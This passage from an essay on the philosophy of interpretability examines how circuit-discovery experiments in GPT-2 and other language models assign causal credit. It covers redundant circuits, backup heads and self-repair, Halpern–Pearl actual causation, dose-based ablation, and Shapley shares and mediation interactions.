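Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, and the circuit still picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges lead from the prompt's words to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's logit in the intact network. The circuit gives the head the words to copy but not the input that determines where it attends, so it probably attends evenly to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of the other name, because "John" appears twice. If so, the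 circuit reaches the right answer by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described.

In the intact network, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy. When they ran a separate search for each order of the names in the sentences, they still found good circuits without these edges. Whether the three edges are indispensable therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour.

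### The subset-sum proof

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such circuits should be common. They argue that a large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must have nearly the same effect.

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of the amounts from the edges it keeps.
2. Suppose no edge adds or subtracts more than $B$, and every circuit keeps $s$ edges. Divide the possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If the circuits must match on $D$ scores, counting each logit on each prompt separately, the number of cells is at most

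$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

3. A network with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of this size. If that is more than $K$, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, so their scores differ by at most $\delta$.
4. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one. If a cell contains more than that number, it must contain two circuits with little overlap.
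5. Suppose the full network always prefers its chosen word by at least $\gamma$. A circuit whose logits all stay within less than $\gamma/2$ of the full network's will choose the same word.

The counting argument shows that two circuits are close to each other, but the next and final step requires both to be close to the full network. Chen and colleagues assume that they are. Without that assumption, the two circuits might be close to each other but far from the full network.

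The counting condition is also hard to satisfy. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and there are about $6 \times 10^{45}$ ways to keep half of them. Even if $\delta$ is as large as $B$, matching on just 21 scores gives about $10^{46}$ cells, more than the number of circuits. A more detailed graph has far more circuits, but a real test also has many more scores to match, because it uses many prompts and thousands of possible next words. The evidence that GPT-2 has low-overlap circuits comes from the experiments, and the proof explains how such circuits could arise.

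### Four components and a threshold

Even if Chen and colleagues are right that a network contains many sufficient circuits, a particular set of components may still have generated the answer, as a small example shows.

Four components add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to a score, for a total of 8 in the intact run, and the network gives the right answer if the score exceeds 3.5. The components that add 3 and 1 would be enough by themselves, since they make 4. So would the two that add 2 each, and these two circuits share no components. No single component is necessary, because removing the largest still leaves 5.

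By the standards of circuit discovery, this network has several equally good circuits and no common core. In the intact run, however, all four components contributed, giving a score of 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8. The pairs show what could have produced the right answer after a researcher removed the other components, so they are not competing explanations of how the intact network reached 8.

The network adds all four numbers before it compares the total with the threshold, so the process that led to the right answer included all of them. Someone might object that if the thing to explain is the right answer and not the score of 8, perhaps it makes no sense to ask which components were responsible, because the network had more than it needed. That surplus does mean that no pair deserves special credit, but all four numbers were still part of the process.

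The number of sufficient circuits also depends on the test, since a looser test passes more circuits whatever the network is doing. If the score had to exceed 7.5, only the full set would pass, although every component would add exactly what it did before. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this with another search method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible word.

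The example does not answer Franklin-Hall, however, because it assumes that the network has four components. Suppose a researcher replaces the two components that add 2 with two directions, one for their sum and one for their difference. The score depends only on the sum, so the first direction adds 4 and the second adds nothing, which leaves three contributors instead of four. The amounts also depend on a choice of zero, as they did for the suppressor.

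This supports a moderate form of the fourth view. The question "Which components generated the score?" has no answer until someone specifies what counts as a component. The network's equations then determine the answer, and anyone who knows the contributions of the original components can calculate those of the two directions. The existence of many sufficient circuits does not support a stronger form, which holds that there is no fact about what produced the output even after researchers have chosen the components.

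### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes something close to this example in real language models. The work started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which a model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle based on *The Lion King* but answered "Simba" when researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary.

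The experiments used three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", a model must get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

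Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

These alternatives were much more common when the model had been unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was under 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures mean little, but simple addition predicts the pattern. In the four-component example, the intact score of 8 is 4.5 above the threshold of 3.5. Two removals that each spoil the answer and have no component in common would have to take away more than 9 in total, but the components add up to only 8. If the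 threshold were 5.5, removing the component that adds 3 would be enough, and so would removing the two that add 2 each.

The neurons' effects were roughly additive, since a scaled sum of their individual effects explained between 84% and 90% of the variation across subsets. Disjoint subsets can therefore each change an answer by removing enough of the same total, without belonging to different mechanisms. Yavuz's results cover only 12 neurons, most of them chosen for their individual strength, and Yavuz did not generate text to check whether the disjoint subsets change what the model writes.

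Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how little a random-neuron control can rule out. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because that activity barely varied between questions. The answer depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. Researchers who count alternative groups will include groups like this one unless they also test each group with activity from other questions.

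### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

If different circuits are different samples of one computation, it shouldn't matter much which one a researcher finds. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) defend a view like this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured the same kind of agreement between circuits but drew the opposite conclusion.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
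|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a sequence of words | Indirect objects |
| What varied | How common the words were, and which prompts the search used | Seven choices of analysis, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the score |
| Circuits | 75 | 3,218 different ones, from 7,561 usable settings |
| Overlap in edges | 37% to 79% on average | 4% for the median pair |
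| Agreement on which prompts a circuit gets right | 78% to 93%, leaving out the smallest model | 60% |

Makou and colleagues gave models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the next word should be "D". They used one method to search for circuits in five conditions: prompts made of rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture. The circuits for rare words tended to be larger and to use different edges. But edges that appeared only in one group's circuit helped almost as much on the other groups, so these differences may not mean that the models handle rare words in their own way. In every model but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full circuits.

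They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow a different rule after each of two cues, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. The method then found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their edges.

Another of their tests is less informative. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another group, and the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But in the later layers, the stream at that position may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model worked it out.

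Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give the same explanation of a system, as documentation under the European Union's AI Act might require. Out of 15,840 combinations of published analysis choices, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly used. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

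Much of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. If the statement mentions only layers and both circuits are the same size, the rate falls to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. That is still a lot of disagreement about where a model performs a simple task.

Mahale's reply to Makou and colleagues relies on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so knowing that one circuit got a prompt right barely helps predict whether another did. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

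The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Makou and colleagues' circuits were right between 88% and 96% of the time on average, excluding the smallest model. Two circuits that are each right 96% of the time will agree on about 92% of prompts even if their mistakes are unrelated, and at 88% they will agree on about 79%. The agreement Makou and colleagues report is therefore no higher than would be expected by chance. Their better evidence is that edges found with one group of words help with the others, which Mahale did not test.

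Mahale's figure also includes many circuits that barely work. A third of the usable settings kept only ten edges, and accuracy was as low as 51%, about the same as guessing between two names. Low agreement is expected among circuits that perform near chance. It is more telling that kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where circuits were right about 95% of the time.

Accurate circuits can therefore fail on different prompts, which counts against treating them as copies of one another. But circuits that are parts of a single sum could also fail on different prompts. Suppose that on some prompts the first of the four components adds only 2 instead of 3. The circuit made of the first and last components then reaches 3 and fails, while the other pair still reaches 4. On other prompts, one of the middle components might add 1 instead of 2, and the middle pair would fail instead. The intact network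 would score 7 in both cases and give the right answer.

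## Components whose removal changes nothing

In the four-component example, removing one component left the answer correct but lowered the score, which showed that the component had contributed. Sometimes removing a component doesn't change even the score. Two small cases show that such a component may still have contributed.

Suppose the output is $y = \max(a, b)$, so either component can make it 1 by itself. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, removing either leaves $y$ at 1 because the other is still on. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose instead that $b$ switches on only when $a$ is off. While $a$ is on, it produces the output alone, but removing it turns $b$ on, so $y$ is still 1. Philosophers call this preemption.

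### Freezing the other component

Courts face the same problem when two fires are advancing on a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. The house would have burned anyway, yet many juries would blame the first fire. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use this example to introduce a definition of an "actual cause", which is what brought about a particular event, as opposed to what could bring about events of that kind. Applied to a network, their preliminary definition (they call it very close to the final one) counts a component's value as an actual cause of an output if:

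- the component had that value and the output occurred;
- there is some way of holding other components fixed so that changing this component changes the output, and holding them fixed in that way would not have disturbed the output by itself;
- the proposed cause includes nothing superfluous (if someone lit a match and sneezed, the sneeze is not part of what caused the fire).

| | Overdetermination | Preemption |
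|---|---|---|
| Intact run | a = 1, b = 1, y = 1 | a = 1, b = 0, y = 1 |
| Remove a and let b respond | b = 1, y = 1 | b = 1, y = 1 |
| Remove a and hold b at its actual value | b = 1, y = 1 | b = 0, y = 0 |
| Remove a and hold b at 0 | b = 0, y = 0 | b = 0, y = 0 |

In the preemption case, the experimenter freezes $b$ at 0, its value in the intact run, and then removes $a$. The output falls to 0, so $a$ was a cause. By the same definition, $b$ being off was not a cause, because switching $b$ on could never lower the output.

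Holding $b$ at its actual value of 1 doesn't help with overdetermination, because it keeps the output at 1. Halpern and Pearl therefore let the experimenter hold $b$ at 0, which makes each component count as a cause. Their definition likewise counts each of two arsonists as a cause of a forest fire when either one's match would have been enough. It also counts each as a cause when the fire needs both matches, so it doesn't separate substitutes from components that work jointly. Under a stricter rule that allows only actual values, neither component is a cause by itself, but the pair is, because removing both lowers the output to 0. Such choices remain controversial. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential accounts of actual causation, but also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's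 account. Halpern and Pearl have also revised it several times.

Defenders of the generative view are right that removing a component can fail to reveal what produced the output. But the remedy for preemption consists of two interventions carried out together, so an interventionist can accept it and only has to give up the rule that a component did nothing if removing it changes nothing. Overdetermination is more of a problem for the generative view, because when both inputs are 1, the equation doesn't determine which of them "became" the output.

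### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, make a similar distinction for language models. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all later components respond as usual. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the original run. For a prompt $u$, let $Y$ be the output, $z'$ the new value of component $Z$, and $m(u)$ the original values of all the other components, $M$:

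$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\; M = m(u)) - Y(u)$$

In the preemption case, removing $a$ has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1.

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. In a transformer, the direct effect of removing a component is the loss of what it adds directly to the logits, provided the researcher holds the final rescaling step fixed. Overdetermination is less of a problem for direct effects because the logits are a sum. If two heads each add 1 to a logit, the direct effect of removing either one is to lower the logit by 1. If the logit were instead the maximum of the two contributions, removing either one alone would leave it unchanged.

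However, measuring direct effects requires freezing too many components for it to be a general test of what caused an output. If an experimenter freezes GPT-2's name movers, for example, the heads that make them attend less to "John" appear to do almost nothing. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this problem because it allows the experimenter to freeze a backup while leaving the name movers free to respond.

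### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across preemption in GPT-2 while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had identified all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names about equally, and two had mostly copied the subject's name.

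The backup heads also exposed a weakness in faithfulness as a test. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the complete 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But removing more heads from the smaller circuit reduced its performance much more than removing the same heads from the full network, which had backups. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for completeness, meaning that a circuit should respond to further removals as the full network does. Even their 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A search for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the network diverge found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

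One suspected cause of backup components is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

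Another part of the compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred word and lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that word was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains the arithmetic. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The difference of 0.7 looks like repair, although no other component has taken over the early component's job.

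The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that had the effect in the intact network is responsible for the answer, or the circuits that compensate for its loss, and they suggest using Halpern's work on actual causation to decide. That work supports choosing the original layer, because freezing the later layers at their original values exposes its effect. The later layers are responsible for what they contributed in the intact run, but not for the extra they would have contributed after an ablation.

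Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair outside these narrow tasks by ablating single heads in several models on ordinary training text. They measured it as the gap between a head's direct effect and the effect of ablating it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

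Some of the repair came from normalization rather than from any attention head or MLP. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies every other component's contribution. By a rough estimate, this rescaling alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and warned that some of it may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no input could produce. They were less worried about circuit discovery, because heads differ so much in importance that even a large underestimate seldom changes which heads appear most important.

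*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. A researcher who ablates components one at a time may find the component that acted but will miss its backup, and will miss both causes in a case of overdetermination. Overdetermination could arise in a network if two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, so that losing one barely matters. Mueller knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, and noted that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected. The paper recommends ablating components where they are on and also switching them on where they are normally off, which would reveal the effect of either neuron.

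Researchers can also miss components by measuring only the final output. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found an internal feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but had not explained how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature itself, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

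### Removing the main heads to find the backups

Preemption may be easier to detect than overdetermination, as Mueller observes, because researchers can remove the components they already know about and see which others begin to matter. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a systematic search:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
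2. Remove the known heads, such as GPT-2's three name movers.
3. With those heads gone, ablate each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second effect is than the first.

The subtraction matters because a head that is equally important in both conditions is not a backup. Any growth in a head's effect is an interaction between that head and the ones already removed.

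Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can be insufficient. To see why, add a third component to the preemption case that is always off and connected to nothing. While $a$ is on, this component and $b$ have the same activity. Ablating either has no effect, and the output is equally insensitive to small changes in both. Once $a$ is gone, ablating $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the useless component still does nothing. (Anyone who could read the equations would know the difference without an experiment, so the proof limits what these measurements can show, not what the intact network contains.)

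On the indirect-object task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The search then ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network and 77% for the best score computed only after the removal, without the subtraction. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the search's figure dropped to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

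These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for the heads with the largest effects. In a more convincing test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while freezing the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact run, which applies the Halpern–Pearl remedy to real heads. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that the search ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the figure for random heads varied widely. Even after the drop of 0.90, the logit difference was still about 1.4, so these heads can't be the only thing preserving the answer.

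Another experiment tested whether the search could complete a circuit that lacked backups. The effect of removing the name movers differed by 0.47 between this circuit and the full network. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced the mismatch to 0.24. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more than ablating the top-ranked heads did. A circuit can therefore match the full network's response to a removal without containing the right backups.

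The search worked less well when Gong and colleagues applied it to other groups of heads. Its scores agreed with the results of freezing in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. On eight other models, the heads it selected always completed a circuit better than random heads did. On five of them, the selected heads also beat the next most relevant heads of the same type, which is a stricter comparison.

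GPT-2's eight documented backups are already active in the intact network, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. By their measurements, the backups directly add a total of 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal and 1.68 after it. The loss from freezing the backups is also 0.57, by coincidence. In the preemption case, by contrast, $b$ adds nothing until $a$ is gone.

### Ablation as a dose

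Ablation may not switch on backup components if they are already active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is a fixed relationship between components that also operates in the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the verdict's strength. They varied the core's signal gradually rather than only removing it.

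Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value of 2. In general, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original one, here −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $2(4 - 0)/(-4) = -2$. Zeroing this neuron doesn't remove its signal about the verdict. It pushes the signal well past the value for the opposite verdict. Setting neurons to their average activity is safer overall, but when the two statements in a pair produce similar activity, a small error in the midpoint becomes a large dose. Some pairs received doses as large as 5.1.

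At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For each unit, they patched in its activity from the partner statement, where the core had received the corresponding dose, and recorded how much the verdict's lead fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, a unit's contribution came close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

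Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope, which passes on the core's signal, a relay, and a unit with a negative slope, which works against the signal, a counterweight.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributes about −1.79 logits to the verdict on its own and has a slope of −1.16 with respect to the core's signal. In the normal run, it opposes the verdict by about 2.95 logits. Setting the core's signal to the neutral midpoint reduces this opposition to 1.79 logits, so the verdict loses less than it otherwise would, even though the neuron still opposes it.

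Ahmad and colleagues selected the later units before running any doses, by searching the weights for units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. These proportions could differ for units selected in another way.

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at +½ and −½, depending on the model. This is an easy test because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. A slight curve predicted the results better than a straight line. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. The evidence supports a gradual response on average, but each point averages hundreds of pairs, so sharp switches at different doses could also produce this slope.

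The weights partly predict the strength of the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the match doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it tracks a unit's effect in the normal run about as well as its slope.

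For GPT-2, they used two of the three name movers as the core and examined the ten heads of the published circuit that come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes: five backups, the third name mover and one of the heads that lower the right name's score. This suppressing head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the five backups' slopes add up to about −0.31. On this measure, the drop in suppression mattered more than the backups' extra help. Two other backups barely responded. The second suppressing head followed a curve, which straightened when the researchers also controlled the first. The count of seven depends somewhat on which runs are included in the fit. Leaving out the normal run disqualifies two of these heads and admits one that comes too early in the network to respond to the name movers.

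Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, which is too little to support their claim that their law is the single explanation Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but most of their experiments swap one natural value for another, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

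### Whether the two studies agree on what a backup is

The two studies describe the same heads in different terms. Gong and colleagues say that ablation activates a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues say that it releases a coupling that was already there. These descriptions are compatible. In the preemption case, let the dose $\lambda$ be the value of $a$, so that 1 is normal and 0 is removal. Then $b = 1 - \lambda$, which fits the law with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1. A perfectly silent backup is a unit whose two terms cancel in the normal run. A backup that stayed silent until most of the signal was gone would violate the law, but Gong and colleagues don't report one. They found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed more of the name movers.

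The methods do disagree about which components to pick out, as three invented units show:

| Later unit | Own contribution | Slope | Normal run | Signal removed | Size of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent backup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | grows |
| Backup that already helps | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | grows |
| Suppressor that eases off | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | shrinks |

Each unit makes up for 1 logit of the loss, and Ahmad and colleagues would call all three counterweights. Gong and colleagues search for effects that grow in size, so their method would find the first two and rank the third below a component that does nothing. The three belong together in a study of how much damage an ablation conceals, but only the first two do the missing component's job, which is what "backup" ordinarily means.

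As a group, GPT-2's documented backups resemble the second row because they favour the right name even in the intact network, so "counterweight" is a misleading term for them. The comparison is approximate because one study measured direct effects, while the other also included effects through later components.

### Where a silent backup belongs

A backup that contributes nothing in the ordinary run is not part of the generative basis of the output. In the preemption case, $a$ supplied the 1 without any contribution from $b$, and the freezing test gives the same result. GPT-2's backups, by contrast, contributed directly to the score for "Mary" in the ordinary run, so they belong to its generative basis, although their share is smaller than an experiment on the damaged network would suggest. The suppressing heads also belong to it because they lowered that score.

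Whether a silent backup is part of the mechanism for a capacity depends on the conditions the capacity covers. A hospital's emergency generator helps keep the lights on only during a power cut. Nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use, and McGrath and colleagues remark that robustness to such damage looks like a waste of parameters. If the capacity in question is completing these sentences under normal conditions, a silent backup is not part of the mechanism, and it would fail Craver and colleagues' recording experiment because the task never activates it. The second kidney differs because both kidneys were already working.

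A head that is inactive on one kind of sentence may be active on others. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names in more general text. The backups also began moving names when they received the name movers' usual input. The backups are therefore part of GPT-2's broader capacity to copy names. If the dose law holds across the natural range of activity, the backups should contribute more on prompts where the name movers' signal is weak, even without ablation.

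If a component were inactive on every possible prompt unless an experimenter removed something else, it would not be part of the generative basis or of the mechanism of any capacity the model uses. It would matter only for explaining how the network responds to damage. Neither of the two 2026 studies gives a clear example of such a component.

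## Components that matter only together

Removing a component can hide its contribution if another component takes over. But when an effect depends on several components acting together, removing any one of them eliminates the whole effect, which exaggerates that component's contribution.

Suppose the output is $y = a \times b$, where the components $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone in the corrupted run leaves $y$ at 0, but restoring both raises it to 1. Removing either one from the clean run lowers $y$ by 1, which is the full difference between the runs. The two removal effects therefore add up to 2, although the runs differ by only 1.

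Transformers often multiply one computed value by another. An attention head, for example, multiplies the information at each position by how much it attends there, so a name mover head promotes "Mary" only if it both attends to that name and copies it.

### Sharing the credit

One way to make the credit add up is to use the rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, a researcher restores the components to the corrupted run one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount it adds. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ is restored first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets one half.

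| Output | Restoring one component adds | Removing one component costs | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $(a + b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Product, $a \times b$ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Maximum, $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The share is one half in every row, although the three networks work differently. In the sum, $a$ does add one half to the output, but in the other two no component does so at any point in the run. The share is an average over several experiments, and averaging removes the information that distinguishes joint action from substitution.

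Shapley proved that only this rule meets four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets nothing, and when two outputs are added, each component's shares add too. This is a good reason to use the rule when someone has to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that the division describes how the network generated the output. The network reached 1 by multiplying two values, so asking how much of the product came from $a$ is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Both components belong to the generative basis, and the equation already describes how they produced the output.

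### Where the interaction enters a patching experiment

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that ordinary patching results contain joint effects like this one. They start from mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure.

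In a patching experiment, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and the patched component to blood pressure. The bypass is everything that carries the change around the component. A transformer always has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past every component.

There are four possible outputs. In $Y_{10}$, for example, the bypass comes from the clean prompt (1) and the component's activity from the corrupted prompt (0). Three quantities follow:

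$$\text{pure indirect effect} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The pure indirect effect is how much restoring the component adds, and the natural indirect effect is how much removing it subtracts. The natural effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction. Researchers usually measure importance by removal, so their figures include the interaction. In the product case, $a$ has a pure effect of 0, a natural effect of 1 and an interaction of 1. The Shapley share is the pure effect plus half the interaction.

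Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the pure effect as the part that flows exclusively through the component. The word "pure" is misleading because this effect also depends on the corrupted prompt, which serves as the background. Swapping the roles of the two prompts swaps the pure and natural effects and reverses their signs, but leaves the interaction unchanged. Neither effect is a property of the component alone, and the interaction measures how much the choice of background matters.

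They also prove when the interaction is small. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ the average curvature (the second derivatives) of the final score over the region between the four runs. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

The interaction is therefore zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the score are additive. It is also small when both changes are small. If the corrupted prompt lowers $a$ and $b$ only from 1 to 0.9, removing $a$ lowers the score by 0.1 and restoring it raises the score by 0.09, so the interaction is 0.01.

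In practice, how closely the rankings of heads by each effect agree depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared these rankings in GPT-2 small using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

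The similarity of the prompts may not fully explain the 0.919. If each sentence is equally likely to be the clean or the corrupted prompt, positive and negative interactions cancel in the average, even when they are large.

Interactions are also rare in the artificial transformers that researchers often use to evaluate methods for finding circuits. These come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. A method could therefore do well on these networks without being able to handle components that act jointly.

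### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Inserting the strongest name mover head's clean activity into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, the largest increase for any head. Removing the same head from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction of −2.28 means that the head matters much less when the rest of the network is working normally, as we would expect from self-repair.

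The nine heads that help to detect the repeated name have the opposite profile. Inserting one of them into the corrupted run has almost no effect, because that prompt has no repeated name and the other heads in the chain are not performing their functions. Removing one from the clean run does lower the logit difference. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by removal, but only one ranks that high by restoration. Researchers who rely on one ranking will therefore miss either some backups or most of the heads that prepare the name movers' input.

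A head's interaction term doesn't reveal which other heads it interacts with. To find out, researchers have to remove heads together. If $L$ is the loss from a removal, then

$$L(a, b) = L(a) + L(b) + X(a, b)$$

where $X$ is the cross-interaction. It is −1 for the product, because removing both components costs 1 while the separate losses add up to 2. It is +1 for the maximum, where removing either component costs nothing but removing both costs 1. A larger set has a term for every group of two or more components, which makes about 67 million terms for the circuit's 26 heads.

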